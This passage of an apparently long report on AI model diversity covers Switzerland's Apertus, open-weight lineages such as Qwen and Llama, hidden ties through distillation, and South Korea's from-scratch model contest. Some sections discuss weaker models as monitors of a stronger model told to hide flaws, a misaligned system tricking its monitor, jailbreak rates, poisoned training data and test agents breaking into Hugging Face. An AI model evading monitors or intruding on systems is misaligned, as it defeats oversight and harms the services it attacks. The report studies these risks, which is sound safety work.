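Switzerland has funded an additional model lineage without waiting for the market to fail. In September 2025, its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model they trained from scratch with public money. Apertus cost very little by the standards of frontier developers and is well behind their models. Its value for safety depends on how independent it is and on what a weaker model can do for people who mostly use stronger ones.

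### What Switzerland built and who paid

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights). In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. They trained the larger model on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), not counting failures and downtime. They estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours, including overheads.

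According to Swisscom (2025), a telecoms company and project partner, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and related research models, and the ETH Board, which oversees the two institutes, contributed money. The board allocated CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028 to the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus (ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*). At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the computing time would be worth about $25 million. The computing time and the board's funding, which also support other research, would then total roughly $50 million, a quarter of the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers.

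The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and sound, handles documents four times as long as the first version could, and can reason step by step before answering. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Apertus 1.5* that they continued training the 1.0 weights, on 2 trillion more tokens for the large model and 4 trillion for the small one. Switzerland therefore still has one model lineage. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

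### The data rules

The team trained only on openly available data. It removed text from any website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies crawled years earlier. This reduced the English text by about 8% and the rest by 4%. Software replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and filters removed the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages. To stop the model from memorizing long passages, the team left about 2% of tokens out of the calculation used to correct its predictions.

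Some of these rules made the model weaker. In a trial with the small model, removing post-training data with unsuitable licences cut the score on one strict version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 51% to 25%, though several reasoning scores hardly changed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accepted the loss so that others could use the model lawfully.

They also published the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data, and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages, which open-weight releases don't normally include. But AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an outside assessment of the model's public training-data summary, gave the summary grades of C and C+. The full list of datasets is public, so the low grades mainly concern how well the summary describes them.

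### How independent Apertus is

Apertus has its own weights. The team started from random numbers, so the model inherited no flaws from a parent.

Its training text is much less distinctive. The English web text comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that other developers also use, and Hugging Face and others had already filtered most of it. Other developers' models also influenced the selection. Hugging Face trained the filter for one large collection, FineWeb-Edu, on ratings by Meta's Llama 3, and the Swiss team used a Qwen model to help rate computer code. The main difference from other developers' data is the unusually large share of non-English text.

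Apertus is a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The team adapted the model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, from one by the French developer Mistral. They also changed the function inside each layer and the procedure that adjusts the weights. With these two changes, a smaller test model learned as much from 30–40% fewer tokens. They may also make Apertus's errors slightly less similar to other models' errors, since Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture increased agreement on wrong answers.

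Apertus relied most on other developers' models during post-training. The examples it was trained to imitate included about 300,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats with ChatGPT. For the next stage, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, the team collected answers from two Llama models, three Qwen models and Apertus itself. A scoring model built on Llama rated most of these answers, and Qwen3-32B rated those to politically or morally controversial questions. The team deleted mentions of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from the examples, which stops Apertus from claiming to be someone else's model but doesn't remove subtler habits learned from other models.

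The second version added more shared sources. Xu and colleagues turned images into tokens with software from Emu3.5, a Chinese model, and used other open-weight models to write missing captions. They used a Qwen speech model to generate audio of the users' side of about 640,000 conversations. One of their sound datasets, AudioMCQ GeminiCoT, includes reasoning traces that came from Google's Gemini, judging by the dataset's name.

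Apertus's base model is therefore independent, but the assistant built on it depends on other models' answers. Given the results of Cloud and colleagues, the assistant probably did not pick up hidden traits from Llama or Qwen, but visible habits can pass to any model trained on another's answers. Someone who needed a more independent checker could post-train the published base model without using other models' answers.

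Apertus also depends on one company, Nvidia, for hardware and training software. The team trained the model on Nvidia chips with a modified version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and distributes the weights through Hugging Face, which Nvidia is trying to buy. Two models that share a chipmaker can still have different aims, but a shortage or an export ban could stop work on both. CSCS's director, Thomas Schulthess, argues in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous. Apertus fits that description, since Switzerland can run and change it without anyone's permission but could not easily build the next version without American chips.

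### How far behind it is

The computing needed to train a model is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the weights afterwards. For the 70-billion model this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴. Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed count and got 6.74 × 10²⁴. The 2 trillion tokens added for version 1.5 increase the total by about an eighth, which leaves it below the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

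The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released two months before Apertus. The Grok 4 figure is about 74 times the figure for Apertus. At the efficiency the Swiss team achieved, all of Alps would need seven years to do that much training. Frontier developers rarely publish such numbers, so comparisons with the models of late 2026 would be even rougher.

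The first version's test scores were well below those of open-weight models of similar size. These are percentages from Hernández-Cano and colleagues:

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
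| Programming (HumanEval, ten tries) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Everyday situations, several languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |

Llama even answered questions about Switzerland better than Apertus did. Apertus scored 31% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which random guessing would score about 25%. Frontier models from the same summer scored above 85% on the hardest part of the test.

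Scale explains only part of the gap. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has fewer than half as many parameters but was clearly better at mathematics. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had been trained to solve problems with checkable answers, while Apertus had not. The 70-billion-parameter model was also only slightly better than the small one, and the team suspects it set the learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) too low but had no time to check. Version 1.5 added training on problems with checkable answers, and its reasoning mode raised the small model's mathematics results by up to 20 points.

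The first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch, according to Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus. He called that gap enormous in a field that advances every three months (Swissinfo, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The Swiss team took ten months to go from version 1.0 to 1.5. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

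### What a model behind the frontier can contribute

Apertus has too few users to change the effective number of lineages much, so it would have to be useful in some other way. By September 2026 people had downloaded it four million times, but the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments.

Apertus could be used to check other models, since a checker doesn't need to be as capable as the model it checks. In 2023 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-3.5 review programs written by the stronger GPT-4, which had been told to hide flaws in some of them. GPT-3.5 passed the most suspicious programs to human reviewers, and this caught far more of the flaws than simpler precautions did. But the capability gap between Apertus and a current frontier agent is probably much wider than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Apertus gets three in ten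 hard science questions right, so it cannot assess an argument in advanced biology, although it might detect that an agent has deleted files without being asked to.

Apertus is also fairly easy to trick into giving harmful answers. On a standard test, tricks written by people worked on the large model 36% of the time, compared with 8.5% for EuroLLM-22B, another fully open European model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose not to train Apertus to resist such tricks, since anyone can remove that resistance from an open-weight model, and left the job to filters that deployers add. That choice is sensible for a general model but bad for a monitor, because a misaligned system could use similar tricks on the model that watches it. Apertus may also be lenient towards Llama and Qwen models, because it learned from their answers and AI judges tend to favour models like themselves.

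Apertus's role as a fallback is better established. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the canton translates administrative documents with a version of the small model that Artificialy fine-tuned for it. The cantonal migration office handles personal papers in several languages, so it benefits from a model that runs in-house. The Basel news outlet Bajour also runs Apertus locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts. These services could continue even if every foreign supplier switched off its models.

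More demanding work could not continue as easily. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, has a service that answers questions about the city. The main version had just moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and Liip tried Apertus 1.5 on a copy. Its head of generative AI, Josef Kruckenberg, told Swissinfo that the new Apertus was more useful than the old one and more likely to indicate when it had no answer, but that it still too often added information that was not in the sources. Liip had not used it for clients. Artificialy, which likes the model for translation, says it is not yet as good as other open-weight models at the multi-step tasks that companies increasingly give to AI agents.

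The project also taught its engineers to keep thousands of chips working together for months, which meant finding a fault in Nvidia's driver and patching the operating system. When they tried a faster number format late in training, the model got worse, so they switched back. A government can't buy this experience quickly in an emergency, and it could lose what it has if the engineers leave for companies that pay more.

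Apertus is probably most valuable for safety as a research subject, because outsiders can trace its behaviour back to its training. The team planted passages from old books in the training text, some once and others up to 128 times, to measure how repetition affects memorisation. It also added poisoned examples for studies of sabotage. If Apertus behaved strangely, researchers could search the data for the cause, go back to an earlier saved copy, and retrain it without the suspect documents. Outsiders cannot do this with closed models or most open-weight ones. The findings could help developers of every model lineage, even if nobody used Apertus for anything else. The main weakness of this argument is that some forms of misalignment may appear only in models much more capable than Apertus.

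### Who decides what a public model values

A state that pays for a model could also use it for propaganda, or to promote the views of the party in power. The Swiss team tried to guard against this by publishing a charter of 11 articles. Among other things, the charter calls for neutrality on contested questions and forbids the model to seek power or protect itself. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each article. This is weak evidence of public consent, since few people would object to a principle such as writing clear and accurate answers. People are more likely to disagree over particular answers about immigration or abortion.

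For the first version, Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, scored how well answers to controversial questions followed the charter. Its scores thus influenced how Swiss values applied to the most sensitive subjects, and any blind spot it has on Chinese politics could have affected them. Xu and colleagues gave the small 1.5 model a separate training stage based on the charter but released the large one without that stage.

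A different government could write a partisan charter, so openness is the better protection. Anyone can compare the published charter with the model's behavior, and a user who dislikes the result can start again from the version saved before the model was trained to follow the charter. A publicly owned model available only through a ministry's website would lack both safeguards.

Governments could also distort a model by accident if the researchers building it know little about what people need. Commercial developers learn this from millions of conversations a day. In September 2026, the Apertus team arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an AI assistant made by the Swiss company Proton (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)).

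### Proposals for larger public developers

Several groups want governments to spend much more. In 2024 Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal of Vanderbilt University argued that the United States should build, own and run AI systems itself instead of relying on contractors for national security work. A public developer could have spared the Pentagon much of its trouble with Anthropic. But it would have to train competitive models every year, at a cost of billions of dollars, and hire engineers who can earn far more at private companies than as civil servants.

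Countries would share the cost of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, estimated that such a laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, several hundred times what Switzerland has spent. Others prefer the example of Airbus, which European governments helped to create so that their small aircraft makers could together compete with Boeing. An Airbus for AI would sell products, so it would get the customers and feedback that Apertus lacks, but governments would probably argue over which country got the jobs.

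Pooling money reduces diversity. If ten countries each trained an Apertus, the world would have ten more lineages, all too weak to replace a frontier model. If they combined their budgets, it would have one more, perhaps strong enough to check the leaders or take over from them. The single strong model is probably worth more for the safety argument, provided it is added to the existing developers. Some plans for an international project intend it to replace them. Joining forces is also not enough on its own. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed consortium of about 20 institutions and companies, has a budget of €37 million, about the same as the Swiss budget.

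Many governments prefer to pay for computing time and let others decide how to use it. In 2023 a US government task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a shared research resource, and in 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that it also compared to CERN. Funding computing time avoids political control of any particular model and trains researchers at many universities. It is also easier to defend, because the machines remain useful if one project fails. Apertus already takes a large share of Switzerland's public AI computing, and Lavrovsky admits this is controversial.

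However, public computers do not necessarily produce new lineages. A team with limited computer time can get a better product by adapting someone else's base model than by training its own, and a government can then present the result as a sovereign model. AI Singapore has been open about adapting Apertus and several other models for SEA-LION, its project for Southeast Asian languages. The result may serve the region better than a weak model trained from scratch, but it does not add a lineage. South Korea has written rules to keep such adaptations out of its own programme.

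A government that wants more model lineages would have to reserve some of its computing time for new base models. The Swiss AI Initiative gave researchers 8.5 million GPU-hours in its third round of large projects, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That is about enough to train one more model the size of Apertus.

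## Open-weight releases: the descendants of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek

A team that cannot afford to train a base model can usually download one. Most teams start from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, or from Meta's Llama, and those that want a very large model often choose one by DeepSeek, also a Chinese company. Governments that encourage open-weight releases hope to reduce the control of a few companies. In one sense the releases do this, because anyone with the weights can run and change the model. Their effect on the variety of models in use depends on what those teams would have done without them.

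An open-weight release adds a base model that no single company can withdraw, but it also gives thousands of developers a reason not to train their own. Suppose four developers each have a quarter of all usage and their own base model, so the effective number of lineages is 4. A fifth developer publishes an open-weight model that takes five percentage points from each of them, which leaves all five lineages with 20% and raises the effective number to 5. If one of the original four decides that training no longer pays and rebuilds its product on the open model, the shares become 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The effective number falls to about 3.6, lower than before the release. The release causes no such loss if the teams that adopt the open model would otherwise have rented a closed one.

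### Family trees on Hugging Face

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these declarations to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models then on the site, some nearly 40 generations deep. They compared the models' labels, such as licence, languages and task, and found that related models resembled each other more than random pairs did. Models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, so developers seem to change a base model in the same few ways. The researchers didn't compare the models' behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether related models share flaws.

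The findings on documentation matter more for safety. A parent model's description is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have an automatically generated description. Someone who downloads a fifth-generation derivative may have no easy way to learn what it inherited. The family trees also omit any parent that an uploader did not declare and list each size of a model as a separate family, so they are a poor basis for counting lineages.

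Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads instead, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which covered 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. To remove automatic traffic, they counted at most one download per user per day, and for most results they ignored models more than a year old. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Their share fell sharply after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that large numbers of hobbyists adapted, and the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, as DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of recent downloads.

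The shares that Longpre and colleagues give for the ten most popular uploaders on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025 imply an effective number of between 18 and 22 uploaders. That number may overstate the diversity of developers, because the largest uploader, LM Studio's community account with 16.4%, doesn't train base models but converts other people's models into formats that run on ordinary computers. Counting vendors in a ministry's contracts has the same weakness. The figures also mix language models with image generators.

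### An effective number for open language models

The best figures on which models new ones are derived from come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Lambert and Brand campaign for more American open models, but their data are mostly public. They tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models and recorded which of them was listed as the parent of each new derivative, excluding format conversions and derivatives with five downloads or fewer. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By then Llama's share had fallen from a peak of 44% to 11%, and Google's Gemma had about 10%.

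If the remaining 10% is split among many small lineages, the effective number of lineages among new derivatives is 1 / (0.69² + 0.11² + 0.10²), or about 2.0. Other measures give higher numbers.

| What is counted | Date | Largest family | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New derivatives of language models | February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | 2.0 |
| All derivatives of the Qwen, Google and Meta models | August 2026 | Qwen, 52% | 2.6 |
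| Downloads of language models since November 2023 | March 2026 | Qwen, 46% | 3.1–3.7 |
| Text processed by the leading open models on OpenRouter | January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31% | 3.8–5.2 |

The second row uses Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, which Constellation Research quotes along with the totals for Google and Meta. Such counts are rough, and in the same month Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. The last two rows give ranges because Lambert and Brand do not state some families' shares.

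OpenRouter passes users' requests to many models, so its figures are closer to actual use than downloads are. Its traffic became less concentrated, while the derivatives became more so. DeepSeek had up to 75.6% of this traffic in June 2025, which puts the effective number below 1.8. Six months later its share was less than half that, and a model that the phone maker Xiaomi had released in December already had 27%. People who pay for each request can move to a better model in an afternoon, whereas a team that has fine-tuned Qwen has to repeat that work to switch. However, Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a source because its users and its selection of models are unrepresentative.

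All four rows treat everything called Qwen as one lineage, though Alibaba has trained many Qwen base models. If six unrelated base models shared Qwen's 69% equally, the figure in the first row would be about 10 instead of 2. But Alibaba's models are related, because it trained them on overlapping data and used large Qwen3 models to train the small ones, so the true figure is between 2 and 10, and probably nearer to 2.

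Three model families have led open-weight development in little more than two years. Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, Llama for 44% in August 2024, and Qwen has since reached 69%. The effective number of lineages is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, so it can be at most 1/s² when the leader's share is s. That gives at most 3.1 lineages under Mistral, 5.2 under Llama and 2.1 under Qwen. A hospital that fine-tuned Llama in 2024 may well still run the result, so the models in use are more varied than the latest uploads. But a flaw in Qwen would affect most of what people have built recently.

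### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, shows how a public project can move between other developers' base models. It trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, but version 3 came in two forms, one adapted from Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. TechNode (2025) reported in November that the programme had left Meta's models for Qwen. AI Singapore did adapt a version 4 model from Qwen3-32B, but Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes another adapted from Gemma 3. The programme thus still drew on two outside lineages, with Qwen replacing Llama.

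Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore's version added 100 billion tokens of text in Southeast Asian languages, about 0.3% as many. The added training was enough to put the model first among open models of its class on AI Singapore's own regional test, but it is unlikely to have removed flaws that came from the original 36 trillion tokens.

The effect on global diversity was slightly negative. In the February 2026 figures, moving one percentage point of derivatives from Llama to Qwen lowers the effective number from 2.01 to 1.96. Losing Singapore's own base model, which was weak but separate, matters more.

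In return, Singapore gained the ability to switch base models. AI Singapore has its own collection of regional text, its own tests and a team that knows how to adapt a model, and it can apply all of these to whichever base is best that year. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, or a serious flaw emerged, the programme could probably switch faster than the Pentagon replaced Claude. Switching may become harder as the programme relies more on Qwen's particular features. A later AI Singapore model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, keeps Qwen3.6's tokenizer and was made using logit distillation and model merging. Logit distillation trains a student model to match the probability a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. This is easiest when both models divide text into tokens in the same way, which favours a teacher from the same family.

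### Distillation as a hidden tie

A family tree based on shared weights omits what models learn from each other's answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, its large reasoning model. Lambert and Brand count 24.7 million downloads of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. It has DeepSeek's name, but its weights began as Qwen's and its habits of reasoning came from R1. A government that used it alongside Qwen and R1 would be using three products from at most two lineages.

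Developers can also train on the outputs of closed models, usually against the wishes of the companies that made them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the US Congress that month. Both accusers would benefit commercially if lawmakers acted against cheaper competitors, and outsiders can't see the logs. If the accusation is true, three developers that look independent have all trained on Claude's outputs, and Claude has influenced other companies' open models. Developers would use the exchanges in post-training, which needs far less text than pretraining, so 16 million could matter even though they are a tiny amount of text compared with a base model's training data.

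The effective number as defined so far ignores such ties. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count closely related species, and they deal with it by adding a similarity score z for each pair, which is 1 for a lineage compared with itself and 0 for two unrelated ones:

effective number = 1 / (sum over all pairs i, j of zᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ)

Three unrelated lineages with equal shares count as 3, but they count as 1.5 if every pair has a similarity of one half. The same assumption would lower the figure for new derivatives in February 2026 from 2.0 to 1.3. Nobody has measured how similar the lineages are in their hidden flaws, so this result is an illustration of how large the correction could be, not an estimate.

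In the subliminal learning experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a student model picked up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, mainly when the two had the same starting weights. Most of the results described earlier came from OpenAI's models, but *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that researchers have also found the effect in a small Gemma 3 model and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which people have downloaded 133.8 million times. If one developer fine-tunes that Qwen model and publishes a dataset of practice problems it generated, anyone who trains another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the dataset meets the condition of shared starting weights. The two developers may not know of each other, and a family tree of models would not record the link.

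The paper suggests that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power. That would do little to reduce the risk here, because people with modest hardware use LoRA to adapt open models. A more practical precaution is to take synthetic data from a different base model, although this makes the two lineages' visible behavior more alike.

### How far behind the open models are

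An open lineage is a better safeguard if it is nearly as capable as the closed models it might have to check or replace. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the gap at two to five months, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026).

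The lag may be somewhat longer in cybersecurity, where *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Estimates also depend on the choice of test. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag somewhat. Even ten months is much less than the roughly two years by which Apertus trailed the leaders at its launch.

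Most of the strong open models are Chinese. According to Hugging Face (2026), Chinese models accounted for 41% of the site's downloads in the year to spring 2026. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. The main exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab and Trinity-Large from Arcee AI. A buyer who insisted on an American supplier could therefore still get a model built on a Chinese one.

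Developers keep releasing new base models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes ten open-weight designs from January and February 2026 alone, by companies including Arcee, MiniMax and Canada's Cohere. Few will attract many users. In the summer report's figures, 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face received 99.2% of all downloads. Most releases therefore have little effect on everyday exposure to a shared flaw, but they are still useful as backups and independent checkers.

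US policy may slow the Chinese developers, which had used foreign data centres to get round the limits on chip exports to China. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely. The open lineages would become more evenly balanced if other developers filled the gap with their own base models, but otherwise users would be left with ageing or closed models. The rule could also make the remaining models more alike by encouraging distillation, which needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities independently.

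### What a release costs in safety

An open-weight model is a good reserve because its release is permanent, but this also means that a mistake cannot be undone. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can change it for every customer or switch it off. The developer of an open model can only publish corrected weights and ask people to use them. Anyone who has built a derivative would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, and many would not know they needed to. But a bad update to a closed model reaches everyone at once, while copies of an open model change only when their owners change them.

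Safeguards against misuse are also much weaker. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, usually at little cost. Some developers barely train their models to refuse at all. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM 5.3, used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

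Licences offer little protection against dangerous uses, because a developer that forbids them can't count on even direct derivatives keeping the prohibition. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives have a different licence from their parent model, and that most of the changes are from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original licence.

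How much harm a release adds depends on what people can already download. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have made it futile to reserve strong hacking abilities for trustworthy users. That may be right for the abilities open models already have, but it is a poor reason to release models with stronger ones early. When open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, defenders have that long to find and repair weaknesses with a new closed model before everyone has something comparable. The first open model at a new level of capability ends this period, and later releases at the same level give attackers little more.

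Supporters of open weights can cite an incident that fits the safety argument for diversity. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate. It had first asked closed frontier models to analyse the captured attack code, but they declined, according to baeke.info (2026). It then gave the job to GLM-5.2, a model from a separate lineage that it ran under its own control.

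But the closed models refused because their developers had trained them not to handle attack code, and there is no sign that they were protecting the intruder. The incident is a good reason to keep a capable model that no outside company can restrict, but it is weaker evidence that different lineages have different aims. GLM-5.2's readiness to help also worried SaferAI. Closed developers could provide much of the same benefit by giving verified security teams versions that refuse less often, although those teams would then need approval in the middle of an attack.

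### The releases that add most diversity

A converted or fine-tuned copy of Qwen, however useful it is, adds almost nothing to the number of lineages. A new base model adds more, especially when its developer trained it on different data and without another model's answers. Publishing the base model as well as the finished assistant lets others do their own post-training and avoid whatever the developer's post-training introduced.

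Publishing the training data helps outsiders check whether a model is as separate as its developer says. This has become less common. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Apertus is unusual in that it meets nearly all of these conditions, but its weakness is capability.

A model's size affects whether its release changes what people use. Models below 10 billion parameters receive about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen leads that class with 44%. A good small model from a new lineage would reduce users' shared exposure to Qwen more than another large one would. Large models are more useful for checking frontier systems, and newcomers can win users quickly in that class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, released in 2025, had about 20 times as many downloads 180 days after release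 as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same point.

A government that wants diversity at the least risk would do best to support a new base model about as capable as the strongest existing open one. This would add an independent lineage that could not be withdrawn once released, while giving attackers little new. A model well ahead of the others would be a better check on the frontier, but it would give everyone its abilities sooner. In either case the government would be paying for independence, but a developer short of money or time has a strong incentive to start from Qwen's weights and call the result its own.

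## Proving where a model came from: South Korea's contest for home-grown models

When South Korea began paying companies to build sovereign models in 2025, it required them to train the models from scratch. In January 2026 it expelled Naver, the country's largest internet company, for using a component of Alibaba's Qwen. Another contestant, Upstage, faced an accusation of copying that rested on a statistical mistake. The two disputes show why a government needs to define "from scratch" before funding such models, and why it needs a reliable way to check whether they qualify.

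### Five teams and a rule

The science ministry launched the programme in June 2025 to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam's *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG* puts the budget at 200 billion won, or about $150 million. On 4 August the ministry chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It turned down several others, including Kakao and KT.

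The ministry offered computing power, data and help with hiring. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, SKT, LG, NC, Upstage Selected as "National AI" Teams* reports that Upstage, NC AI and LG would each get 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. Naver and SK Telecom got none in the first year because they were renting chips to the programme for their rivals to use. The ministry also planned to buy 10 billion won of data for the teams to share, supply 20 billion won of broadcast and video material, and give each team 2.8 billion won for its own datasets. It would match the salaries of researchers hired from abroad, up to 2 billion won a year, though only Upstage asked for this.

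The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained. This preserves variety less well than the US Air Force's engine contest, which kept the losing company in production. But the Korean companies had other sources of income, so losing the subsidy would not necessarily end a model's development.

The contest was open only to original models. The call for proposals, as Digital Today quotes it, defined an original model as a domestic model that "carries out everything from model design to pre-training", as opposed to a derivative of a foreign model. That definition excludes a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, but it leaves open how much of someone else's work a team may use in building its own model.

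### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for long lists of unrelated numbers centred on zero.

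LayerNorm weights are not centred on zero. They belong to small layers that rescale the signals passing between the large ones, and they usually start at exactly 1 and stay positive. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction whatever their origin. If both lists have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, and their variations are unrelated, then

cosine similarity ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²)

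When the numbers vary by 18% around their average, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.18²), or about 97%. Two unrelated models could therefore produce Ko's figure.

The Pearson correlation, r, avoids the problem by subtracting each list's average before comparing the lists. *solar vs glm*, the analysis page behind the accusation, gives an r of about 1.0 for GLM and INTELLECT, which is derived from GLM, and about 0.02 for GLM and Phi, which are unrelated. The page now concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model descends from another.

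Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the charge at a public verification meeting in Seoul, where the company presented its training records. Critics had also found that Upstage's published code resembled someone else's. According to Digital Today, Kim replied that Upstage had reused open-source code from Hugging Face so that developers could run the model easily, that the licence allowed this, and that the company had since corrected the attribution. That code runs a finished model, so it is not evidence of where the weights came from. Afterwards the industry called for a scientific verification system, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*.

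### Naver's borrowed encoder

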